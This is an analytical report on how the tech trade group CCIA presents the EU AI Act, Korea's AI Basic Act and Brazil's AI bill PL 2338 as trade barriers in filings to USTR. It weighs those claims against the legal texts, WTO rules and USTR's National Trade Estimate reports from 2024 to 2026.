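# CCIA's "Key Threats to Digital Trade" reports and foreign AI laws

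## What are CCIA's reports, and how do they reach the US government?

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a US-based trade association of technology companies. Each autumn it sends a long list of foreign laws and practices to the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the agency that negotiates and enforces US trade agreements. In CCIA's view, these laws and practices make it harder for American technology companies to sell abroad. CCIA also publishes short summaries of the list, several of them under the title "Key Threats to Digital Trade". The October 2024 and October 2025 editions cover laws and bills on artificial intelligence, including the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act and Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338), a proposed general law on AI. Critics dispute that such laws belong on a list of trade barriers. Part of the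 dispute is about the meaning of "barrier", a word USTR uses more loosely than most readers would expect.

### The association and its members

Seven technology chief executives started CCIA in 1972, according to its own history. Competition was one of its first causes, and in 1973–74 it submitted a white paper on anti-competitive conduct by IBM. In 2011 it told a congressional hearing that China's internet censorship was a trade barrier. CCIA now has its main office in Washington, with others in Brussels and the United Kingdom, and says its members employ more than 1.6 million people.

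CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* page lists board members from Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, lists CCIA among the associations it belongs to. In March 2026, CCIA (2026) announced that Nscale, which builds AI infrastructure, had joined its European branch. Google and Amazon develop AI models and also rent other companies the computing power to run theirs, so a foreign AI law can affect more than one part of their business.

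Foreign rules matter to these companies because leading US technology companies make over half of their sales abroad, according to CCIA's *2025 Trade Barriers for Digital Exports* (2025). In its full comments to USTR, CCIA (2025) adds that developing AI takes very large investments, which companies need foreign customers to recoup. This argument is sound as far as it goes, because a model costs roughly the same to train whether customers in one country or fifty buy access to it. Losing a large market therefore hurts more than it would in a business whose costs rise with each sale.

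### The National Trade Estimate report

CCIA writes its list for the National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers (NTE report), which Section 181 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to publish every year. USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) describes the report as an inventory of significant foreign barriers to, or distortions of, US exports, US investment abroad and US electronic commerce.

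Each September, USTR and the Trade Policy Staff Committee, a group of officials from several agencies, publish a call for comments in the Federal Register. Anyone may respond, and CCIA filed in the same docket as Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes much of what the technology industry asks for. USTR then decides what to include in its report and sends it to the President and Congress at the end of March.

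USTR gives commenters 14 categories of trade barrier. Some are traditional, such as tariffs, import licences and food-safety rules. Others can easily cover an AI law, such as technical standards and testing procedures, protection of trade secrets, and restrictions on services. The 2025 call for comments is somewhat broader on digital matters than the 2024 one. USTR's *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024) had a separate category for electronic commerce, with restrictions on internet-enabled services as an example. In 2025 USTR moved digital trade under services and gave as an example "discriminatory or burdensome barriers to cross-border data flows", so a commenter may complain about a data rule that is burdensome but not discriminatory.

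USTR also asks commenters to name the relevant law, to emphasize anything that may violate a US trade agreement and, where possible, to estimate how much exports would grow if the barrier were removed. It asks them to give the estimate as one of four ranges, from under $25 million to over $500 million, and to explain their method.

A listing in the NTE report can bring a complaint to the attention of trade negotiators, and USTR says the inventory helps it in negotiations and in enforcing trade law. The listing has no legal force of its own, so it does not change tariffs or bind foreign governments. USTR also keeps the complaints it leaves out of the report for possible use in later talks with trading partners.

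USTR imposes penalties under section 301 of the same Trade Act, which lets it investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or other measures. Section 301 covers breaches of trade agreements, as well as practices that USTR finds "unreasonable or discriminatory" and that burden or restrict US commerce. Each case needs its own investigation and findings. An NTE entry is neither required nor sufficient for a case, but it gives investigators a starting point.

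USTR has already used section 301 to investigate foreign digital policies. It opened investigations into digital services taxes, which are levies on the revenue of online businesses, then suspended its actions while governments negotiated a global tax framework, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2025 CCIA filed comments in a section 301 investigation that covered Brazil's digital trade policies. Private parties can also request an investigation. In January 2026 two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Altimeter, filed a *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) over South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. They withdrew it in March, according to Financial News' *U.S. investors withdraw Coupang 'Section 301' petition, but dispute with Korea continues* (2026).

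Accounts differ on how much weight the yearly comments carry. In its press release for the 2025 edition, CCIA (2025) called such filings "one of the primary bases" for USTR's choice of barriers. USTR promises only to take comments into account, and a year earlier CCIA (2024) wrote more modestly that USTR "considers the responses". The evidence that the NTE report itself matters is stronger. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent told clients in *Next Foreign Trade Barrier Report May Inform US Trade Negotiations* (2025) that the Trump administration had relied extensively on the previous report in shaping its tariffs. However, trade lawyers have an interest in persuading clients that comments are worth filing.

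CCIA also reaches the same officials through its comments for the Special 301 report, a separate USTR review of intellectual property. Despite its name, this review is not a section 301 investigation. In its January 2026 comments for the review, CCIA (2026) added a section on AI regulation and licensing mandates in Brazil, India and the EU. CCIA's filings also reach Congress. The House Judiciary Committee cited page 168 of CCIA's 2024 comments in a report on South Korea's treatment of American companies.

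### The documents and their dates

"The CCIA report" can mean any of several documents. The one CCIA submits to USTR is the full comments, which run to more than 260 pages in the 2025 edition. CCIA first describes twelve categories of barrier, the ninth of which is "potential challenges to the development of AI", and then lists its complaints by country. Brazil and South Korea take up about 14 pages each and the EU about 22, with separate entries for many of its member states. AI accounts for only part of those pages, which also cover subjects such as satellite licences and streaming quotas.

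*2025 Trade Barriers for Digital Exports* is a four-page global summary with a paragraph or two on each of the twelve categories. It explains CCIA's general position on AI, but it is of little use for checking a claim about a particular law because it names countries mostly in passing.

The regional papers, titled "Key Threats to Digital Trade", come between these two. In 2024 CCIA issued them for the EU, Asia and the Pacific, the Middle East and Africa, the Americas and the United Kingdom. CCIA's *Key Threats to Digital Trade 2025* (2025) for the European Union summarizes each law it covers in a few sentences. CCIA also publishes an interactive map, and the accompanying *Global Digital Trade Barriers* page repeats the global summary nearly word for word. A claim that appears in the summary, on the map page and in a regional paper has one origin, so the repetition adds no evidence.

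The dates are easy to confuse, because CCIA's summaries carry the year of filing while USTR names its report for the year of publication.

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| USTR's call for comments | 3 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 |
| USTR's deadline | 17 October 2024 | 30 October 2025 |
| CCIA announces its filing | 17 October 2024 | 30 October 2025 |
| NTE report that the filing feeds | 2025 | 2026 |
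| USTR releases that report | 31 March 2025 | 31 March 2026 |

A footnote in CCIA's global summary for 2025 mistakenly calls the document an "October 2024 summary" written for the 2025 NTE report. The same footnote links to the comments for the 2026 report, the summary quotes trade figures for the whole of 2024, and CCIA's online library dates it 30 October 2025. Someone probably carried the sentence over from the year before. The full comments have a smaller discrepancy, as their cover is dated 29 October.

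### What CCIA counts

CCIA says the 2025 edition lists 516 barriers in 61 countries. The table of contents in the full comments has 62 entries, which matches the country count if the EU, a bloc, is excluded.

CCIA's count of barriers includes proposals as well as laws. Of the 67 barriers that CCIA identifies in the EU and its member states, governments had enacted 41 and were still developing the other 26, some of which may never become law. For example, the European Commission was still exploring whether to make large websites pay telecom operators for the traffic they generate. The barriers also differ in scope. They include both the AI Act, which applies across the EU, and a Maltese rule on where gambling companies keep copies of their data.

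CCIA lists only three of its 67 European items under challenges to AI development, compared with 20 under data localization and cloud restrictions and 12 under taxes. That count understates AI's share, because some items in other categories also concern AI, such as a proposed EU law on cloud and AI infrastructure. Still, CCIA's campaign has mainly targeted data rules and taxes, and AI regulation is a recent addition.

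CCIA cites the size of the trade as evidence that the subject matters. In 2024, US companies exported $729.7 billion of digitally deliverable services, meaning services that a supplier can provide over a network. The US surplus in these services was $282 billion, compared with the $256 billion that CCIA's previous edition gave for 2023. For the euro area alone, CCIA gives exports of about $200 billion and a surplus of $107.6 billion. The export totals come from US government statistics, but CCIA gives inconsistent figures for digitally deliverable services as a share of all US services exports, with 66% in the full comments and 63% in the global summary for the same year.

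These figures show that the sector is large, but they do not measure what any foreign law costs it, which is the estimate USTR asks for. The category is much broader than the technology industry, since banks, insurers and consultants deliver services over networks too. The surplus grew by $26 billion in a year, which is some evidence against the claim that barriers are severely restricting the trade, although it might have grown faster without them. CCIA has more direct evidence for its claim that barriers are spreading, a finding by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that barriers to digitally enabled services rose by 25% worldwide between 2014 and 2023.

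### Burden and discrimination

Some of the 516 entries are complaints about rules that cost every company money, wherever it comes from. Others are about rules that treat foreign companies worse, either explicitly or in practice. USTR accepts all of these for the NTE report. Public Citizen's *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* objects that the report has for years gone beyond policies that explicitly discriminate. World Trade Organization (WTO) law is narrower, and the relevant treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), places different obligations on governments for each kind of rule.

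The AI Act is CCIA's European example of a general burden. In the regional paper, CCIA complains of compliance costs, late technical standards and vague definitions, which it says affect "U.S. and global firms". Most of the Act's duties apply equally to developers from Paris and California. GATS leaves governments a good deal of room for such rules, and a law does not breach it merely by being expensive to follow. Its preamble recognises governments' right to regulate services, and Article VI mainly requires them to administer general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially in the sectors they have agreed to open. Article VI also provides for further rules to keep licensing requirements and technical standards from becoming unnecessary barriers.

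France's SecNumCloud scheme, which certifies cloud providers for sensitive public work, clearly discriminates in its wording. According to CCIA, it requires a headquarters in the EU, caps foreign ownership at 24% and denies veto rights to owners from outside the EU. An American provider fails because of who owns it, however secure its servers are. Article XVII of GATS, on "national treatment", forbids governments from treating foreign suppliers less favourably than similar domestic ones. This duty applies only in sectors that a government has listed in its schedule of commitments, subject to any limits written there. It also does not cover services that a government buys for its own use, which fall under a separate WTO agreement on procurement. CCIA asserts that France is violating both agreements, but this is the legal opinion of an interested party, not a ruling.

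It is harder to establish that a law discriminates in effect. Malta requires licensed gambling companies that keep their main servers abroad to copy essential data continuously to a server in Malta. CCIA concedes that the rule is "formally nationality-neutral" but argues that it burdens American and other non-EU operators more, which rely on global cloud networks. Austria's 5% tax on digital advertising applies only to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million, which CCIA says leaves out most domestic suppliers.

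Article XVII can apply to such rules, because formally identical treatment still counts as less favourable if it shifts the conditions of competition towards domestic companies. But a complainant has to compare similar companies, so it is not enough to show that most of the companies paying are American if they are simply the largest and a local rival of the same size would pay too. A footnote to the article adds that governments need not compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages that come from being foreign, which would seem to include the ordinary difficulty of learning another country's law. In Malta's case, a local company with its servers in Germany has to set up the same copy as an American one, which weakens the complaint. Austria's tax is more open to challenge, particularly if CCIA is right that Austria openly aimed it at foreign providers.

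Article XIV of GATS may permit even a discriminatory rule if the rule is necessary to protect, among other things, public order, health or personal privacy, and the government does not use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

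## What do the reports say about the EU, Korean and Brazilian AI laws?

CCIA's *2023 Key Threats to Digital Trade* (2024) for the EU, last revised in February 2024, listed the AI Act under "Other", alongside laws on media freedom and foreign subsidies. By October 2024, CCIA had created a category called "Potential Challenges to the Development of AI", and in 2025 it made this one of the twelve "key threats" in its global summary.

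The category is still small. It held three European entries, of which the regional paper describes only the AI Act, and 9 of the 248 entries in CCIA's 2025 paper on Asia and the Pacific. Many earlier entries concerned drafts. CCIA's *2024 Key Threats to Digital Trade* (2024) for Asia and the Pacific covers Australian plans to regulate high-risk AI, a Vietnamese bill and a Japanese bill. CCIA listed the Japanese bill even though it expected the law to resemble the White House's AI commitments and executive order.

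In its full comments for 2025, CCIA grants that governments regulate AI with "the legitimate aim of promoting safety", but warns that they may also be protecting local companies. It lists typical faults. Some laws blur the duties of developers, who build a model, with those of deployers, who use it. Others force companies to disclose source code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or judge risk by "inaccurate risk proxies such as compute thresholds or business scale". The entries on the EU, Korean and Brazilian laws repeat versions of these complaints, but none alleges that companies must disclose source code or weights.

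### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, grading students and judging creditworthiness. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and check that the system complies with the Act before selling it.

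A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

CCIA complained in both February 2024 and October 2025 that the EU AI Act's definition of "high-risk" is too broad and vague. The complaint about vagueness is fair. The Act lists the sensitive purposes, and Article 6 exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, but companies have to judge for themselves whether a product fits the exemption. The European Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on the question.

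CCIA is less convincing when it says the Act leaves unclear who is responsible for what. The Act defines providers and deployers separately and lists the duties of each in Articles 16 and 26. Some cases are still hard, mostly those where a company substantially modifies a system it bought and so takes on the provider's duties.

CCIA writes that providers must submit a "sufficiently detailed" disclosure of their training data. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", which should take account of trade secrets, according to the Act's preamble. Developers must therefore describe their sources but need not hand over the dataset. Competitors may still learn something, since the Commission's July 2025 template requires the names of large public datasets and of the web domains that supplied the most text. CCIA also worries that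 the Commission will apply EU copyright law to models trained elsewhere. It has reason to, because the preamble extends the copyright duty to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained.

CCIA's best objection in 2025 was that the EU's timetable left companies little time to prepare. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies by following harmonised technical standards, but European standards bodies were still writing them. CCIA expected none before mid-2026, and the high-risk duties were due to begin that August. It also feared that the European standards would differ from the international standard ISO 42001, so that companies would have to meet both.

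The Commission accepted the point about timing and in November 2025 proposed postponing the high-risk duties, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed the deadlines in 2026 through a law known as the "AI omnibus". The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025.

In February 2024, CCIA gave the maximum fine under the EU AI Act as 6% of worldwide turnover, the figure in the Commission's original proposal, although negotiators had since raised it to 7%. The 2025 paper gives the correct figure but not its scope, mentioning "fines reaching 7% of global turnover" just after complaining about the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Under Article 99, the 7% maximum applies only to banned practices. Breaches of the high-risk duties carry fines of up to 3%, as do breaches by providers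 of general-purpose models under Article 101. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €3 billion for either kind of breach, while a reader of the paper would expect €7 billion.

CCIA also claims that the burden of compliance has led some firms to limit their AI products in Europe, but it doesn't name any. The best-known cases from 2024 are poor evidence for this claim. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it held back AI features, and Meta withheld a model during a dispute over data protection.

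### South Korea's AI Basic Act

In its October 2024 entry on South Korea, CCIA described a bill that a National Assembly committee had advanced in February 2023. CCIA objected to the bill's unclear duties for "high-risk" AI, including a duty to explain how a system reaches its final decision, but conceded that the bill "does not discriminate based on nationality or size".

The entry was out of date when CCIA published it, because the bill had lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Legislators then introduced new bills, merged them and passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. CCIA's concession is about the lapsed bill, so it does not settle whether the law Korea enacted discriminates.

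Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a product runs on generative AI and must label its output. They have further duties for "high-impact" AI, which covers uses in fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. For example, they must manage risks and, as far as is technically feasible, explain the main criteria behind a result. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce safety risks, and some foreign companies must appoint an agent in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

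CCIA made several objections to the Korean law in October 2025, three months before it took effect. It wrote that the law relies on compute thresholds to designate both "high-impact" and "high-performance" AI. This is wrong about "high-impact" AI, which depends on what people use the system for. A model that screens job applicants can be high-impact whatever its size. A compute threshold applies only to the safety duties in Article 32.

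CCIA also argued that the law does not clearly separate developers, deployers and users, and that large developers could therefore be liable for uses they cannot control. This is partly right. The Act defines users, developers, and companies that build AI into their own services, but it places most duties on "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers and those companies.

CCIA's third complaint is that certain foreign providers must appoint a domestic agent "liable for violations". But Article 36 makes the foreign company liable for the agent's violations, not the reverse. CCIA's better argument is that only companies without a Korean address need an agent, and only if they exceed certain levels of revenue or use.

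CCIA thinks this may breach Article 12.5 of the US–Korea trade agreement, which bars either country from requiring a service supplier to open an office or reside there. Hiring an agent is a smaller demand than opening an office, so the breach is arguable at most. CCIA has a stronger objection to the rules on investigations, since the ministry can open one on suspicion or after a report from the public.

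The Act left many details to an enforcement decree, so CCIA lobbied over the decree too. In April 2025 it asked Korea to ease and defer AI duties through subordinate rules, according to Asia Business Daily's *US CCIA Urges South Korea to Adjust 'Digital Regulations' as Non-Tariff Barriers*. That October, in a statement before a summit in Korea, CCIA (2025) listed the draft decree among measures that "unduly target and discriminate against U.S. firms".

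### Brazil's PL 2338

Brazil's PL 2338 was still a bill when CCIA wrote both entries on it. In its *2024 Key Threats to Digital Trade* for the Americas, CCIA objected that the bill could cover everyday business software, did not clearly distinguish developers from deployers, and would make developers pay for any Brazilian content they used in training. CCIA predicted that these payments would in effect stop companies from developing or offering generative AI features in Brazil.

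The 2025 entry drops that prediction, keeps the complaints about payment and about developers and deployers, and adds one about the regulator. The bill would have Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinate AI regulation and write rules for sectors without a regulator, which CCIA thinks might include social media. CCIA pointed out that the ANPD had already investigated technology companies over AI and sometimes issued blocking orders. In July 2024, for example, the ANPD stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' personal data, then lifted the order the next month. It acted under the existing data protection law, which applies whether or not PL 2338 passes.

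The 2025 entry on Brazil's AI bill mentions only its introduction in 2023. It omits that the Senate passed an amended version in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, whose approval it needs to become law. CCIA's main complaint is that the bill would require developers to pay for training material. Senators added that requirement in 2024, but the entry's footnote links to the 2023 text, which does not include it.

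The Senate's version also addresses some of the criticism. It defines developers, distributors and deployers, and sets separate duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Before the vote, senators took social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

The payment duty is narrower than CCIA suggests. CCIA writes that developers would owe compensation for "any data used to train AI models", but the Senate's version would require it only for copyrighted works, and would let research institutions, libraries and some other bodies mine those works without paying. For a commercial developer this is still a large obligation, and an unpredictable one, since nobody yet knows the price.

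CCIA argues that payment is unnecessary as well as impractical. It says that models learn facts and patterns, which copyright does not protect, and that leaving out any one work barely changes a model's performance. But the second point only shows that a single work is worth little to a developer. Millions of works together may be worth a lot, and CCIA itself says that models need "massive, diverse datasets".

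CCIA also suggests that owners can already opt out through robots.txt, a file website operators use to ask automated crawlers to stay away. That works only if the crawler's operator honors the request, and it doesn't help a writer whose book was posted by someone else. The practical objection is stronger, because no developer can bargain separately with the owners of billions of pages. Collective licensing might solve that, at some administrative cost.

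CCIA prefers the American model of fair use, which permits some copying without permission. It writes that US courts "correctly continue to find" that fair use protects the copying needed for AI training, but the rulings had been mixed. In February 2025, a judge in Delaware rejected the defence for a company that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' material. Two federal judges in California sided with AI developers on training that June.

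### Who crosses the compute thresholds?

CCIA relies heavily on thresholds for training compute to argue that AI laws discriminate in effect. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In February 2024, CCIA called this threshold arbitrary and expected it to burden American developers disproportionately.

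CCIA also described the threshold as 10^25 operations "per second", but the threshold is a total, not a speed. A computing cluster that performs 10^19 operations per second reaches that total in a million seconds, or about twelve days. No existing computer performs 10^25 operations per second, so the rule as CCIA described it would not apply to anyone.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Two of the six go into processing the token and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives:

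6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission, although it could argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Korea's decree sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds conditions about the model's technology and risk. The model reaches about a third of that threshold, so the Korean safety duties would not apply to it.

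Most of the developers with models above the EU's compute threshold are American. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, puts models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI above it, along with Mistral Large 2 from the French company Mistral AI. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 falls below it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. CCIA can fairly say that a strong foreign competitor avoids the stricter duties, but it avoids them because it used less compute, and an American company that trained the same model would avoid them too.

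The Korean threshold covers fewer models. Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 3 is above 10^26, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is below it. Because American models fall on both sides, the threshold does not separate American companies from foreign ones, although it may still cover more American companies.

CCIA's other criticism is that a law should look at what a model can do instead of how much compute was used to train it. This is more persuasive, because a capable model such as DeepSeek-V3 falls far below both thresholds. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10^26, so that figure is hardly evidence of hostility to American firms.

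### Burden or discrimination?

CCIA mostly complains about costs that the three laws impose on every company. It alleges far less often that a law treats foreign companies worse, either in its wording or in effect.

| | Burden on everyone | Discrimination in effect | Discrimination in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Vague definitions, late standards, training-data summary, fines | Compute threshold (February 2024); particular difficulty for US and small companies (2025) | None alleged |
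| Korea's AI Basic Act | Labelling, disclosure, investigations | Compute threshold; liability of large developers | Domestic agent for foreign companies |
| Brazil's PL 2338 | Broad scope, payment for training content, overlapping regulators | Heavier impact on US developers because of their scale | None alleged |

CCIA's language has become stronger than these entries support. In its January 2026 comments on intellectual property, CCIA (2026) wrote of "a systemic effort to target U.S. technology leadership" through non-tariff barriers that threaten American AI exports. That is a claim about intent. For some digital platform laws, CCIA cites foreign legislators who said they were aiming at particular American companies, but it cites no such statement for any of the three AI laws.

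Even the Korean agent rule, the one item in the last column, has a European counterpart. The AI Act requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems and, with some exceptions, of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU. CCIA does not object to this requirement in its 2025 entry on the Act.

A Korean tender, which CCIA lists under cloud restrictions instead of AI, discriminates much more clearly in its wording. The government sought bids for a national AI computing centre and related projects worth about $1.1 billion. According to CCIA, the request for proposals included a "domestic companies only" clause, which shut out American cloud providers that had already invested heavily in Korea.

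## What did USTR do with CCIA's complaints about AI laws?

USTR listed the EU AI Act in its NTE reports for 2024, 2025 and 2026, under two administrations that disagreed about the report's purpose. The AI complaint it added about South Korea in 2026 concerns the tender for domestic companies, not the AI Basic Act. In the trade deals that followed, American negotiators won commitments on other digital rules, but none that name an AI law.

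### The 2024 report

Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative under President Biden, released the 2024 report on 29 March 2024, with far fewer digital entries than the year before. In USTR's (2024) press release, Tai said the agency was returning the report to its "stated statutory purpose". She argued that USTR had listed foreign measures in earlier editions without considering whether they might be valid uses of a government's authority. Her examples were South African policies to make the economy fairer after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and restrictions on imports of endangered species. None of these is a digital rule, although the cuts to digital entries caused much of the argument.

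Industry and consumer groups gave different accounts of how USTR's report treated the AI Act. CCIA listed it among the barriers that USTR had omitted or "significantly scaled back". The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a forum of American and European consumer groups, welcomed the Act's removal from the list of digital barriers, but TACD (2024) noted that USTR still listed it for its possible effect on intellectual property. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, criticised the report as a whole, but SIIA (2024) included "elements" of the AI Act among the entries that USTR had kept.

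The consumer groups and SIIA were right. In USTR's *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers*, the EU section on digital trade covers only digital services taxes and network usage fees, which are payments from websites to telecom operators. The AI Act appears five pages earlier, in a two-sentence paragraph under intellectual property. There, USTR complains that drafts of the Act do too little to protect confidential information in source code that companies must disclose to the authorities.

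USTR's complaint differed from those in CCIA's February 2024 paper, which objected mainly to the definition of "high-risk" and to the compute threshold. It was also out of date, because the European Parliament had approved the final text sixteen days before USTR's report came out. Article 74 of that text lets an authority demand the source code of a high-risk system only with a reasoned request, when it needs the code to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Article 78 requires authorities to keep source code and trade secrets confidential.

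The complaint was also odd because in October 2023 USTR had withdrawn American support for proposed World Trade Organization rules that would have limited governments' power to demand source code. It wanted to leave room for regulation at home. Five months later, it objected to a European law that gave regulators that power. Perhaps the complaint remained because it was listed under intellectual property and the cuts were aimed at the digital trade sections.

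### Could USTR leave barriers out?

Fifteen trade associations, including CCIA, raised the matter with Congress on 12 April 2024. Their memorandum, the National Foreign Trade Council's *USTR's Flawed Approach to Digital Trade in the 2024 National Trade Estimate* (2024), counts at least 80 digital measures that USTR had removed from the estimate. USTR had analysed the data localization rules of only seven countries, down from 24.

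The associations argued that the Trade Act did not allow this. The Act requires USTR to "identify and analyze" significant foreign barriers and lists factors to consider, such as a measure's effect on US commerce and whether a trade agreement covers it, but a foreign government's reasons for the measure are not among them. USTR must also report what it has done about each barrier, or why it has done nothing. The associations inferred that Congress expected the inventory to include barriers the US government would not try to remove. Tai's USTR had written in the foreword that the report's purpose was to identify barriers the government "seeks to remove".

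The inference is a good one, because there would be little point in asking for reasons for inaction if the inventory held only the government's targets. But the memorandum goes too far in leaving USTR almost no discretion. At one point it describes a duty to identify "any" barriers, omitting the statute's word "significant", and someone has to judge which barriers are significant. The statute also doesn't make its list of factors exhaustive.

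Bill Reinsch of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the industry's view simply when he told Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2024) that the issue was not whether measures were legitimate for the country adopting them, "but how they affect us". By that standard, the AI Act could belong in the report even if it were a good law.

Another of the memorandum's arguments weakens USTR's complaint about the AI Act. The associations cite exceptions in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement to show that trade rules leave governments room to regulate. One exception allows a regulator to require source code for a specific investigation or examination, with safeguards against disclosure. The power in the AI Act looks much the same, so USTR's only complaint about the Act in 2024 was about something the United States had accepted in its own agreement.

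### The 2025 and 2026 reports

The change of administration settled the dispute in practice. USTR's 2025 report came out on 31 March 2025, ten weeks after President Trump took office. According to *US Multilateral Trade and Policy Developments* (2026), published by the Japan External Trade Organization (JETRO), a Japanese government agency, the report reversed much of Tai's shift and brought back complaints about limits on data flows, among other things.

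The AI Act was also back among the digital entries. Zweifel-Keegan (2025), in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, noted that USTR discussed the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Data Act and the AI Act in turn. NetChoice (2025), a technology trade group, praised USTR's report for "squarely" addressing the AI Act. Public Citizen (2025) deplored the return of AI regulation to what it called Big Tech's "hit list".

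CCIA had filed its comments the previous October. It had asked for much the same thing in autumn 2023, when it identified more than 300 measures, and USTR had cut the digital entries anyway. The difference this time was a new administration. Industry filings can give an administration material, but this episode suggests that they have much less influence over whether it wants to use it.

CCIA's October 2024 entry on South Korea could hardly have guided USTR, since it described a bill that had lapsed. The complaints about South Korea that drew attention in 2025 were about other subjects. Asia Business Daily's *Trade Dispute Sparks Concerns in IT Industry* (2025) highlighted the regulation of online platforms and proposals to apply broadcasting rules to streaming services.

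USTR widened its coverage of AI in 2026. According to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* by Melinda St. Louis (2026), who directs the trade programme at Public Citizen, USTR listed the EU AI Act again and added AI-related policies in five other jurisdictions. Most of these additions had little to do with safety rules. USTR objected to Japanese subsidies for domestic AI capacity and to the way South Korea and Ecuador buy AI for public use. JETRO likewise describes a new section on a Japanese subsidy for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that AI data centres run on.

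USTR's complaint about Korea is close to one of CCIA's. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* (2026) reports that USTR's summary of Korean barriers grew from seven pages to ten and now has a section on AI infrastructure. USTR objected that in May 2025 the science ministry had limited bids for GPUs to Korean companies, probably in the same tender that CCIA had complained about. In Asia Business Daily's *Reporter's Notebook* (2026), a ministry official defended the restriction by citing "specific circumstances".

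| | CCIA's 2025 edition | USTR's 2026 report, as described by St. Louis, JETRO and the Korean press | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: vague definitions, late standards, training-data summary, fines | AI Act listed as a trade barrier | Same law |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act: compute threshold, domestic agent, investigations | Complaint about AI procurement instead | Different measure |
| South Korea | Tender for domestic companies only | New section on GPU and cloud bids | Same kind of restriction, probably the same tender |
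| Brazil | PL 2338: payment for training content, broad scope, regulator | Data protection law and proposed competition rules | None on AI among the policies they name |

St. Louis names only three of the five added jurisdictions, so Brazil could still be one of the other two. The pattern is clearer for South Korea. USTR most visibly took up the CCIA complaint about AI there that was the plainest case of discrimination, and that complaint was not about AI regulation.

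A company reads too much into the NTE report if it cites the report as an official finding that the AI Act discriminates against Americans. In 2026 USTR added statements on value added taxes for dozens of economies, but wrote in the foreword that including such a tax did not necessarily express a view on whether it was discriminatory. Although it applies only to these taxes, the caveat shows that USTR is willing to list a policy before deciding what is wrong with it.

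### What a match can prove

USTR describes public comments as a smaller part of the report than CCIA does. In the 2024 foreword, USTR wrote that it bases the report on information from its own staff, other agencies and American embassies, "supplemented" by public comments and trade advisory committees. In its release for the 2026 report, USTR (2026) again listed agencies and embassies ahead of the public.

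Many others also made submissions to USTR. JETRO counted 167 for the 2026 report. The Consumer Technology Association asked USTR to address foreign measures on AI and other emerging technologies. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, named the AI Act and several other EU laws as barriers. It put the actual or likely direct cost of each law at more than $100 million a year for major American technology firms. The National Foreign Trade Council's *2026 National Trade Estimate (NTE) Comments* (2025) objected to Brazil's copyright rules for AI training, which was also CCIA's main complaint about PL 2338.

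A match on the subject alone is therefore weak evidence that USTR drew on CCIA's complaints. The AI Act is one of the best-known technology laws in the world, and American diplomats in Brussels would have known about it without hearing from a trade association.

Public Citizen goes further and sees a "direct throughline" from industry demands to Trump's trade agenda. Its *Map* (2026) matches the digital policies in the 2026 report with the industry groups that complained about them. For Pakistan, it shows five areas of digital policy and six groups. This is good evidence that USTR and the industry object to the same things, but it can't show which of the six groups persuaded USTR, or whether USTR already agreed with them. Measuring influence would also require counting the complaints that USTR ignored, and CCIA alone complained about 516 barriers.

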